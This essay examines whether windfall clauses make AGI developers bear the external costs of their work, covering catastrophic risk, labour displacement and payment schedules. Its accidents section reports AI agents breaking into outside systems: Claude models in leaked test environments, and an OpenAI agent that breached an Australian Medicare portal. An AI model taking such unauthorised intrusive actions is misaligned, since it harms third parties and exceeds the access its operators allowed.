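# The External Costs of Building AGI and Whether Windfall Clauses Can Correct Them

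## What is an external cost, and what is a windfall clause?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the work a person can do. Its developers, the firms that build it or try to, may do great harm to other people through accidents, lost livelihoods or a global catastrophe. When the developer does not pay for such harm, economists call it an external cost, or negative externality. A windfall clause is a binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large future profits from AI. In 2020 its main proponents argued, among other things, that it would make AI firms bear some of the external costs of what they build. To judge that argument, readers need a few ideas from welfare economics, which are easier to learn from examples about traffic and restaurants than from AGI.

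### External costs, spillover benefits and pecuniary effects

Someone who drives to work pays for the fuel and the wear on the car, but not for the delay and fumes the trip imposes on other people. These are external costs, and CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free online textbook, attributes the overuse of cars to them. Drivers who weigh only their own costs and benefits will make some trips that cost the city more than they are worth.

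An action can also benefit people who don't pay for it, which is called a spillover benefit, or positive externality. A person who gets vaccinated, for example, also protects people who would have caught the disease from her. Too few people get vaccinated for much the same reason that too many drive. The IMF economist Thomas Helbling points out in *Externalities* that a firm's research adds to a body of knowledge on which others build, and that the firm's own returns leave out what those others gain. A developer of AGI may therefore do too much of the work that imposes costs on others and too little of the work that benefits them.

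Pecuniary effects are gains or losses that reach other people only through changed prices or wages. The law review article *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* gives the example of a new restaurant that opens next door to an old one. The old restaurant now has to charge less for its meals and pay its staff more. Its owner loses money, but diners keep what they save on meals, and the staff receive the extra wages. If smoke from a factory next door drifted into the dining room instead, it would harm the diners without giving anyone else a matching gain. Most economists therefore treat a pecuniary effect as a transfer, not a waste, and see no reason to discourage whoever caused it.

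A pecuniary effect can still lower total welfare where markets are not competitive, and it can worsen inequality in any market. But the distinction matters for AGI because when machines do the same work more cheaply, the resulting fall in wages is largely a pecuniary effect. Much of what workers lose goes to other people as lower prices or higher profits. Fairness may well be a reason to help those workers, but it does not follow that the machines should not have been built.

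### Making the actor pay

Internalising an external cost means making whoever causes it bear it, so that they take it into account in their decisions. The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments do this by taxing polluters an amount equal to the harm they cause to others. Economists now call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax.

An exercise in CORE Econ illustrates external costs with a robot factory whose noise disturbs nurses who work nights and sleep by day in the dormitory next door. Robots sell for $340. The first costs the factory about $100 to make, and each one after that costs about $2 more than the last, so the factory stops at 120, when the cost of making another reaches the price. The harm to the nurses grows with output, from about $80 for the 80th robot to about $120 for the 120th. When this harm is included, every robot after the 80th costs more than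 it is worth. A tax of $80 per robot would leave the factory $260 on each sale, so it would stop at 80.

The exercise ends with the tax, but the same cost curves also show the results of two other policies. One makes the factory pay the nurses for exactly the harm it does, and the other gives the nurses half of the factory's profit.

| Policy | Robots made | Harm from noise | Factory pays | Factory keeps | Net gain to everyone |
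|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 120 | $7,200 | nothing | $14,400 | $7,200 |
| Tax of $80 per robot | 80 | $3,200 | $6,400, to the government | $6,400 | $9,600 |
| Compensation equal to the harm | 80 | $3,200 | $3,200, to the nurses | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Half of all profit | 120 | $7,200 | $7,200, to the nurses | $7,200 | $7,200 |

In the bottom row, half of the profit happens to equal the nurses' entire loss, so they are fully compensated, but the factory makes exactly as much noise as it did when it paid nothing. A levy of one half shrinks the profit from every level of output in the same proportion, so the most profitable level stays the same. The levy is also the largest of the three bills. Compensation equal to the harm costs the factory less than half as much and reduces the noise to the efficient level.

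The factory changes its behaviour in response to how much the bill rises when it makes one more robot, not the bill's total size. Economists call this the effect at the margin. A charge internalises an external cost only if it rises and falls with the harm the actor does.

The charge also has to fall on the source of the harm. For years banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used chlordecone, a toxic pesticide that ran off into the water and ruined fishing grounds. CORE Econ notes that a tax on bananas would have reduced the crop but given the plantations no reason to look for a different pesticide. A tax on chlordecone itself would have given them that reason. Similarly, an AGI system's danger depends heavily on how its developer builds and tests it, and the firm's sales or profits are at best a loose proxy for that.

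This is hard to carry out because governments seldom know the external cost of one more unit of anything, and they can only guess at the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes bargain with each other instead of relying on a tax, but Helbling notes that this requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs and no uncertainty or hidden information. A factory and a dormitory might meet those conditions, but a developer cannot negotiate with everyone on Earth.

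### Where the windfall clause comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted a norm that AI far beyond human ability should serve all of humanity, and one that firms could adopt early without giving up their commercial aims. He suggested that a firm distribute its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and give everything above it to humanity as a whole. Hardly any firm expects to earn that much, so the promise would cost almost nothing at first.

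*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, turned this sketch into a detailed proposal. A firm that signs the clause (a signatory) commits by contract to donate a meaningful part of its profits once they reach a level that no firm has ever earned. The report uses an indicative threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. A schedule called the windfall function sets how much the signatory owes at each level of profit, and a body called the distributor receives and spends the money. O'Keefe and colleagues were not very confident that firms should, all things considered, adopt the clause.

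The windfall clause was meant mainly to distribute wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with futures in which a handful of firms end up with most of the wealth from AI. They give four public policy reasons for the clause: to support people who lose their work through no fault of their own, to spread wealth that would otherwise go to a few firms' shareholders, to soften the turbulence of a fast transition, and to strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. None of the four is to make an accident less likely. In the short conference version, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) object to a future of concentrated profits partly because humanity at large will have borne the risk. This is a reason to give people a share of the profits, but it doesn't provide a way to reduce the risk. Later descriptions have kept the emphasis on distribution.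 The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, presents the clause as a way to pay for cushioning the economic disruption that AI may cause.

### The claim that the clause internalises external costs

The stronger claim appears in the 2020 report's answer to the objection that a firm will put less effort into innovation if it must give away part of its largest possible profits. O'Keefe and colleagues first reply that the effect should be small, because the clause applies only to profits that are very unlikely and that make up little of what a firm is worth today. They add that even at the highest profits, the illustrative version lets the signatory keep half of each extra dollar.

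They then argue that some loss of incentive might be acceptable anyway. Innovation is not always good, they write, when many of its possible downsides fall on the public, and the clause "attempts to internalize some of these externalities". They hope this will help steer innovation in less harmful directions and compensate the people who are harmed. They add that in a world of windfall profits the gains from innovation are already large, so distributing them matters more than encouraging further innovation. They also argue that the public, which paid for much of the basic research and education behind AI, may fairly ask for some of its money back.

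The two replies are in tension. If the clause barely changes what a firm expects to earn, it barely changes the firm's incentives today, and it is hard to see how it could do much to steer the firm away from harm. The replies don't contradict each other outright, because O'Keefe and colleagues offer the second as a fallback in case the first is wrong.

For support, they cite a 2017 paper on pricing the risks of biotechnology research and *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016). In the latter, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask the reader to imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but will still share in its risk. They argue that fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. From this they derive a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation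 for people whom others expose to risk, especially where full compensation after the harm would be impossible because the victim is dead or the culprit has too little money.

This is a persuasive argument about what the girl deserves, but we can infer much less from it about how the developer will behave. If the developer had to pay her in advance for the risk, and paid more when the risk was greater, the payment would work like the tax on the factory. A share of the benefits does not work this way, because the developer owes it only if the catastrophe does not happen, and owes no more for having taken a larger risk. Bostrom and colleagues do consider incentives more generally, and warn in a note that making people bear the external costs of a risky activity, without also letting them collect its spillover benefits, could produce worse incentives than doing neither.

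### Deterring, compensating and sharing

"Internalise" can refer here to three different effects of a payment. A payment can deter harm by making the dangerous choice more expensive for the person about to make it. It can compensate victims after the harm. Or it can share gains by spreading wealth among people whether or not anyone harmed them. Only deterrence is internalising in the strict sense, because it alone makes the cost part of the actor's decision.

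A single payment can do two of these jobs. If a reckless driver crashes into a house, the law in most countries makes the driver pay for the damage. This compensates the owner, and CORE Econ points out that drivers who know the rule in advance have a reason to slow down. Other payments do only one job. The $80 tax on robots deters noise but gives the nurses no money, while the levy of half the profit fully compensates them without deterring anything. Dividing the same levy equally among everyone in the city would share the factory's gains but leave the nurses with a few cents each.

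France banned the pesticide chlordecone in 1993, after the damage was done, and CORE Econ reports that it may remain in the soil for seven centuries. Twenty years after the ban, Martinique's fishermen blockaded the island's main harbour and won a promise of $2.6 million in aid from the French government. The money was some help to the fishermen, but it came from the state rather than the plantations, and too late to change decisions the growers had made decades earlier.

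Sometimes the goal is compensation without deterrence. Self-driving vehicles may put many professional drivers out of work, and *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* argues that those drivers should receive some compensation but that the technology should not be held back, because its benefits to society probably exceed its costs. A windfall clause might compensate people like them well if the profits materialise and the distributor spends them on the right people. With a reckless training run, however, the aim is to stop the developer from taking the risk at all.

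The sum a signatory owes under the 2020 proposal depends on its profits and the size of the world economy. The calculation doesn't measure harm or the risk the firm took to earn the money. Two firms with equal profits owe the same, even if one spent years on safety testing and the other skipped it. If the clause makes developers more careful, it has to do so indirectly, by changing how much they stand to gain from winning.

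## Which costs of building AGI fall on people other than the developers?

A payment tied to profit could still have much of the effect of a payment tied to harm if profit and harm tended to rise together, which depends on the kind of harm. The costs of AGI to outsiders range from the death of everyone on Earth to more expensive phones. Developers already bear a noticeable part of some of these costs and almost none of others. A few that people strongly resent are mostly not external costs in the economist's sense.

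### Catastrophic risk

An AI catastrophe might begin with a system that its developer can no longer control, or with people who use a system to design something like a new virus. Either way, most of the victims would have had no say in building the system. The developer would suffer too, but it can lose only what it has, which is far less than everyone else would lose.

Comparing the two losses requires a price for the risk of death. American agencies that write safety rules treat preventing one death as worth about $10 million. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the $85,000 or so that the American economy produces per head in a year. For the country as a whole:

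340 million people × $10 million per life × 1% = $34 trillion

This exceeds a year of American output, and it leaves out the other 96% of humanity.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $20 billion on further tests to remove a 1% chance that its next system kills everyone. Removing that risk is worth $10 billion to the firm, or 1% of its value, plus $1 billion if it also counts the lives of its 10,000 employees at $10 million each. The tests cost $9 billion more than that, so a firm that counts only its own losses will skip them. At the same value per life, the tests are worth $34 trillion to the American public, so the firm bears about one three-thousandth of the risk it creates.

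A smaller disaster would leave a similar gap. If an AI system killed one American in a hundred, the loss at the same price per life would again be $34 trillion. The survivors could sue, but the developer is worth only $1 trillion, so it would be judgement-proof for the other $33 trillion.

The people who run AI firms may care about more than their firm's value, and they would die along with everyone else if AGI caused human extinction. But a firm that expects a rival to build the same system anyway will see less reason to wait.

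The $34 trillion is the value of eliminating the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. Jones therefore asks how much the country should spend if money can remove only part of it. His baseline case assumes a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This gives no weight to future generations. If people also care about one future generation as large as today's population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

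Most of these inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

Jones offers a rough test that explains the zeros. He multiplies the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (one half) by the number of years of spending (ten) and by the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The result is 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar buys only 30 cents' worth, and the country should not spend it. Spending is therefore justified only if the danger is fairly large and safety work is fairly effective. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate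 of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He has no comparable evidence on how much safety a dollar buys.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) also arrive at a large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimating that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI. This holds even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which they place at the very bottom of the range among experts. But they compare a risky future with a perfectly safe one, so the 10% is what the planner would give up for complete safety. It doesn't account for spending that does little to reduce the risk.

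Both papers estimate what society should pay to reduce the total risk. It is harder to estimate one developer's external cost, which is the part of that risk its own choices add. If three firms are close to building the same system, the risk may hardly fall when one stops, but it may fall a great deal if one discovers a safer method and the others copy it. Jones sees "clearly huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, but he leaves the choice of policy open.

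### Accidents and misuse

Smaller accidents have already happened, and records of them give a better idea of who is harmed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how versions of the company's model, Claude, broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking ability in an environment that should have been sealed, but a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests left the machines connected to the internet.

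In one case, a model took login credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was there. One of those systems belonged to a security company, which lost credentials as a result. In the third case, a model compromised a company's web application and stopped after it found signs that the target was real.

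Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find these cases. It said it was repairing the damage with the two organisations it had managed to reach, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. The registry's security systems removed the harmful software, so a service that had nothing to do with the tests did part of the clean-up.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The agency's security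 staff found the email a day later. They spent several days confirming the weakness, working through at least one night, and also had to repair it. The breach then led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies.

The agent retrieved some non-public data but did not reach individuals' medical records, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The known damage is therefore modest, and much of the cost is public employees' time, but it is still an external cost.

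Some of the repairs were needed anyway. A criminal could have found the same hole in the Medicare portal, and the agency is better off without it. The weak passwords that Claude exploited in Anthropic's tests also needed fixing. But an unannounced break-in is an expensive way to learn about a flaw, and OpenAI knew about this one for four weeks while the agency did not.

OpenAI has also paid a good deal. Kitson's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on investigating its agents' intrusions, or about $180 million a year at that rate. OpenAI also apologised and promised to set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website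 Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine whether Australia could bring criminal charges against the company.

Costs like these give a developer a reason to take more care next time. But OpenAI's $500,000 a day pays for finding the intrusions, and much of the victims' work starts only afterwards. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October and expected to notify more, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). Each organisation then has to check its own systems and decide what to repair.

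How much a developer pays also depends on how hard it looks for its own accidents. If Anthropic had never searched its records, the organisations that had noticed nothing might never have learned whom to ask for help, and Anthropic would have saved the cost of the search. A charge only on firms that find and report their own accidents would reward firms for not looking.

Customers who misuse a model can impose costs on other people. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters pays the developer for the service, but neither of them compensates the people who lose their savings. Developers try to prevent such uses. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. It had run the tests without those safeguards to measure what the models could do.

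Safeguards also cost money to build, and they sometimes turn away honest customers. The developer bears all of these costs, but most of the harm that safeguards prevent would have fallen on strangers. Bad publicity and lawsuits give the developer some reason to prevent that harm, but a developer that considers only its own finances will still build weaker safeguards than the public would want.

### Displaced workers

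Lost jobs are harder to classify. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $50,000 a year and AI can do her work for $20,000. The firm saves $30,000 by replacing her. If she soon finds another job at $40,000, she loses $10,000 a year. Her loss is a pecuniary effect, and because the firm or its customers gain $30,000, the economy is $20,000 better off. If she finds no other work, she loses $50,000, and the economy is $20,000 worse off, leaving aside whatever her free time is worth to her. The firm saves $30,000 in both cases, so it has the same reason to replace her.

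The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have pointed out in their work on AI and inequality that when total income grows, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But nothing in the market makes them do so.

Many displaced workers will find new jobs, but slowly. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) study such workers when they can borrow little in the meantime. Automation lowers these workers' incomes early on, while many of its benefits arrive later. A firm with good access to credit values a dollar in two years almost as much as a dollar today, but a family behind on the rent needs the money now. In a 2021 draft, Beraja and Zorzi describe firms as "effectively too patient when they automate".

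The harm in this model reaches workers through their wages, so it is a pecuniary effect, but it is also inefficient. The usual argument that such effects cancel out assumes people can borrow against their future income, and these workers can't. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation down even if it has no interest in redistributing income. In a version of the model with realistic numbers, slowing automation to the best speed raises welfare by 4%, and the gains are important even where social insurance is already generous. But the workers in the model have other jobs to go to. AGI might leave many people without such jobs, and more time would not solve that problem.

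A different argument is that firms harm each other when they automate. Laid-off workers spend less, so every firm that sells to them loses some revenue. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which a firm that automates keeps all the savings in wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

In a simple example, ten identical firms can have each task done by a worker for $100 or a machine for $30. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces workers' income by $70 and the firms' total sales by $35. The firm that automates the task saves $70 and loses only $3.50 in sales, while the other nine lose $31.50 between them.

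Machines also cost something to fit into the business, and the cost rises as a firm moves on to harder tasks. Say that it rises by $1 with every percentage point of the workforce that the firm replaces. A firm acting alone will then replace 66.5% of its workers. If all ten could bind themselves to act together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%. (The ratios between wages, machine costs and spending come from the paper, while the ten firms and the $1 are for illustration.)

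Even the owners earn less when each firm decides alone how much to automate. Automation adds $6.13 of profit for every original job if the firms stop at 35%, but only $1.16 if they reach 66.5%. Nobody receives the difference. An informal agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies in the model. A tax on profits leaves automation unchanged because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it, as in the robot factory example. Retraining workers or giving them shares in the firms narrows the gap, but only a tax on automation itself closes it. In the example, that tax would be $31.50 per automated task, the amount that the other nine firms lose.

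The basic model assumes fixed wages, owners who spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and no central bank to respond to falling demand. The result survives when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the first two assumptions. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI could cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. But they find that looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom, though with some difficulties along the way. If they are right, a central bank could offset much of this external cost without slowing automation.

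In both layoff models, the firms that use the machines decide how many people to replace. An AGI developer sells them the machines but bears very little of the resulting harm. Lower consumer spending would affect the developer only to the extent that its own customers cut back.

It is not yet clear how many jobs AI has already taken. Some companies have blamed it for very large cuts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments firm Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and whose chief executive said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Other economists doubt such explanations. In a January report covered by Fortune (2026), the research firm Oxford Economics found no sign of a structural shift in employment in economy-wide data, and suspected that some firms were using AI as a flattering excuse for overhiring.

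A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports no evidence that firms adopting AI advertise fewer jobs. Postings for software developers, whose work is highly exposed to AI, had grown faster over the previous year than postings for other occupations. Employment at firms that bought AI systems for business use grew by 10% in the two years after the purchase.

These numbers are only partly reassuring. Firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, and a firm that adds staff may be taking business from a rival that cuts them. Layoff counts also miss young people who never get hired, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to early signs that AI affects entry-level workers the most. The data also provide little evidence about AGI. A tool that does part of a job can make the worker more productive and worth keeping, but that becomes less likely as the tool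 becomes able to do the rest.

### Dearer electricity and memory chips

Data centres for AI need a great deal of electricity and memory, and their demand can raise the price of both for everyone else. If a new data centre raises the local price of power from 10 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $200 more. The household is worse off, but the companies that sell the power receive the $200. The price rise is therefore a pecuniary effect, which moves money from buyers to sellers. Likewise, when phone buyers pay more because AI developers have bought up memory chips, the chip makers earn what the buyers lose. Higher prices also do some good, because they encourage people to save power and manufacturers to produce more chips. The developer pays the higher prices too, on all the power and memory it buys.

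If a gas-fired power station runs longer to supply an AGI developer's data centre, people downwind breathe dirtier air. This is a real cost rather than a transfer, because nobody receives what they lose. Unless the power station already pays for the harm, the pollution is an external cost, like the fumes from a car.

New power lines can also create an external cost. If a regulator spreads the cost of a line that only the data centre needs across every customer's bill, households help pay for it, and the developer has little reason to ask whether it is worth building. Households can't easily tell how much of a bill increase is a transfer to power companies and how much is a cost the developer should have paid.

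### Costs that arrive before the profit

A signatory to a windfall clause pays only after making an enormous profit, so the timing of the harm matters as well as its size.

| Cost | Can it come before any profit? | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Yes, during training, testing or internal use | More capable systems and less care |
| Accidents with agents | Yes, during testing or internal use | More agents, more capable agents and weaker controls |
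| Misuse | Yes, if the developer sells at a loss or gives the system away | Wider use and weaker safeguards |
| Lost jobs | Yes, for the same reasons | More work that machines do more cheaply |
| Pollution from power stations | Yes, as soon as training begins | More computing and dirtier power |

Of these costs, job losses are the most closely tied to a developer's profit, because a developer that sells more AI will usually both earn more and replace more people. But competition between developers can break this connection. Suppose that a price war in the ten-firm example cuts the price of machine work from $30 to $10 per task. Each firm now replaces 86.5% of its workers instead of 66.5%, so job losses rise by about 30%. Yet the firms' spending on machines, which is the developers' revenue, falls by more than half, from $1,995 to $865 for every 100 original jobs.

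An AI system can cause accidents without being sold. OpenAI's agent was working inside the company when it broke into the Medicare portal, and Claude models, including an internal research version, broke into three organisations during tests. Developers run such tests before release because they don't yet know what a new system can do, and Anthropic ran these without the safeguards it puts on its public models. A catastrophe could begin at the same stage, before the developer has earned anything from the system.

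## How does a windfall clause work, and what would a firm owe?

The windfall function is the schedule that sets a signatory's yearly payments. It determines how much money other people would get and what the promise costs the firm when it signs, perhaps decades before it pays anything.

### From profit to payment

The clause is a contract between the signatory and the distributor that gives the distributor a legal right to the money. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies, but their definition of a firm also covers universities, nations and groups of researchers that try to build AI capable of earning windfall profits.

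Each year the signatory adds up its income before tax, including the profits of its subsidiaries, and divides the total by gross world product (GWP). A body such as the World Bank would supply the GWP figure. The illustrative windfall function then works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Slice of profit, as a share of GWP | Rate on that slice |
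|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues work through the case of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect GWP to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

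The firm would owe $488.12 billion in total, or just under 10% of its profit. It would owe more on the same profit in a smaller economy, because more of that profit would fall into the 20% bracket. World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and in an economy of that size the firm would owe $774 billion.

The calculation covers all of a firm's profit, not only what it earns from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one existing firm that would owe anything, the oil company Saudi Aramco. Its 2018 profit of about $111 billion was 0.129% of GWP, so it would have owed about $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing.

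### Six design aims

O'Keefe and colleagues chose this kind of schedule to meet six aims, including transparency and scale-sensitivity. Tax-style brackets help outsiders easily check what a signatory owes, and dividing profit by GWP ties the sum to the size of the world economy.

Adequacy, the only one of the six aims that refers to harm, means that the payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that prompted the clause. The $488 billion in the example is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

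A signatory should start paying small amounts before it earns a windfall (a pre-windfall commitment), which is the purpose of the 1% bracket. A typical Fortune 500 company already gives away about 1% of its pre-tax profit. Early payments would let the distributor practise with small sums and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

A firm should always keep more money when it earns more (incentive alignment). The brackets achieve this because each higher rate applies only to profit above its threshold. If the clause instead took 10% of a firm's entire profit once that profit reached 1% of GWP, a firm that crossed the threshold by one dollar would owe $118 billion at the 2025 level of world output. It would then have good reason to stay just below the threshold.

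Finally, a firm that signs should still be able to compete with rivals that haven't (competitiveness). The high rates therefore start only once a firm is extraordinarily successful. A firm with a 20% profit margin would need sales worth half of the world's output to reach the 50% bracket.

A signatory would also pay ordinary taxes. The American federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, close to the clause's 20% rate. In the top bracket, a firm would keep half of each extra dollar before tax, but only 29 to 40 cents after federal tax, depending on how much of the windfall payment it could deduct. In the short conference version of the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract could release firms from some of their obligations if the combined burden became unreasonable.

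### What the promise costs on the day of signing

The firm in the example would owe $488 billion a year from 2060, but only if it succeeds. To estimate what such a promise costs at the start, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that signs in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning these profits, a chance they call optimistic. They chose 2060 because AI researchers' median forecast for machines outperforming people at all economically relevant tasks was 2061. For simplicity, they assume that a successful firm will owe the same sum every year for ever.

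Money due in the future is worth less than money today, so the estimate discounts future payments at 10% a year, roughly what internet software firms pay for capital. This gives an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars for signing the clause. That is about 60% more than the $414 million, also in 2010 dollars, given away by the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015.

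The calculation contains a small slip. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar today is worth as much as $1.10 next year, so each year of waiting should divide a payment by 1.1. O'Keefe and colleagues multiply by 0.9 instead, which shrinks it slightly too fast. After 41 years, a dollar is worth 2.0 cents by the usual method and 1.3 cents by theirs. For a yearly payment that starts in *n* years and never ends, the usual method gives:

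expected cost = chance of success × 11 × yearly payment ÷ 1.1ⁿ

If a firm has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion in 41 years, the expected cost today is $1.08 billion. This is 2.6 times what Gilead gave, but a large technology firm could still afford it.

The chance of success and the length of the wait matter far more than the slip. In the table, only those two assumptions change, and the yearly payment stays the same.

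| First payment due in | 1% chance of success | 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years | $1.08 billion | $21.6 billion |
| 20 years | $8.0 billion | $160 billion |
| 6 years | $30 billion | $606 billion |

A firm that sees a 20% chance of owing the money, starting in six years, is giving up an expected $606 billion, more than 500 times as much as the firm in the 2019 example. Even with an 80% chance of paying nothing, no board would treat a promise of this size as routine charity.

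However, the promise always costs the firm just under 10% of its expected windfall, in every cell of the table. With a 1% chance of a windfall and a 41-year wait, the expected profits are worth only $11 billion today, and a large company could easily afford a tenth of that. With a 20% chance and a six-year wait, they are worth $6.2 trillion, so the same share costs far more.

O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because a firm that can see a windfall coming will be less willing to sign. One variation they suggested would let firms with better prospects promise less. But the firm with a 20% chance and a six-year wait would have to cut its yearly payment from $488 billion to about $870 million to bring its expected cost down to $1.08 billion. A late signatory could therefore keep its expected cost that low only by promising almost none of its windfall.

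### What firms would owe today

At the 2025 level of world output, a firm has to earn more than $118 billion before tax to owe anything, and almost $1.2 trillion to reach the 20% bracket. The IMF projects that output will rise to $126.3 trillion in 2026, which would raise the lower threshold to about $126 billion. The next table applies the schedule to several levels of profit, using the 2025 figure.

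| Profit before tax | Payment owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | 0% |
| $150 billion | $318 million | 0.2% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $174 billion | 8.7% |
| $5 trillion | $774 billion | 15.5% |
| $15 trillion | $3.7 trillion | 24.9% |

A few of the largest technology firms now earn somewhat more than $118 billion a year and would owe 1% of the excess, which comes to hundreds of millions of dollars for a firm that earns $150 billion or $200 billion. No firm earns nearly enough to reach the 20% bracket.

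Even these small bills depend on how the contract defines GWP. The figures above convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Economists often adjust instead for how much more a dollar buys in poorer countries, and the IMF puts world output in 2025 at $210 trillion on that basis. The lower threshold would then be $210 billion, and a firm with a profit of $150 billion would owe nothing.

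OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing on either definition. OpenAI's entire revenue in 2025 was far below $118 billion. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion that year and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), an article based on Reuters' reporting of the company's draft prospectus. Sacra, an investor-research site, estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026. Even if all of that were profit, the company would still be below the threshold.

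Anthropic's accounts also show why profit before tax can be a poor measure of success. Dina reports that its full loss for 2025 was $42 billion, of which about $34 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of financing that could later turn into shares. Anthropic reported a larger loss because investors thought it was worth more. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes a paper loss of about $80 billion alongside a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

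Charges like this stop once the financing converts to shares, so they would probably not distort a payment decades from now. A more lasting problem is that a developer can spend nearly all its revenue on research and computing. It may then become enormously valuable while reporting little profit, and its shareholders can get rich by selling their shares without the firm ever owing a payment.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of accounting methods to later work, and want firms to be able to reinvest prudently without penalty. They also consider basing the payment on a firm's stock market value, which managers can't easily push down without upsetting shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

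### Paying in shares instead of cash

A signatory could also pay in shares. It would promise to issue a certain number of new shares to a non-profit distributor if the firm's profits or market value pass a set level. Suppose a firm has 900 million shares and issues another 100 million to the distributor. The distributor now owns a tenth of the firm and has a claim to a tenth of any dividends. The existing owners keep all their shares, but each share now carries a claim to 10% less of the firm's profit.

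The firm could make the same promise with contingent convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares when a stated event occurs. The distributor would hold the bonds from the start, and they would convert only if the firm earned windfall profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying in shares mainly to address a worry about investment. If a signatory must give away cash from its largest profits, investors may prefer a rival that hasn't signed. A signatory that pays in shares could issue new preferred shares to later investors, whose claim on windfall profits would rank ahead of the distributor's. This would make it easier to raise money, but at the distributor's expense.

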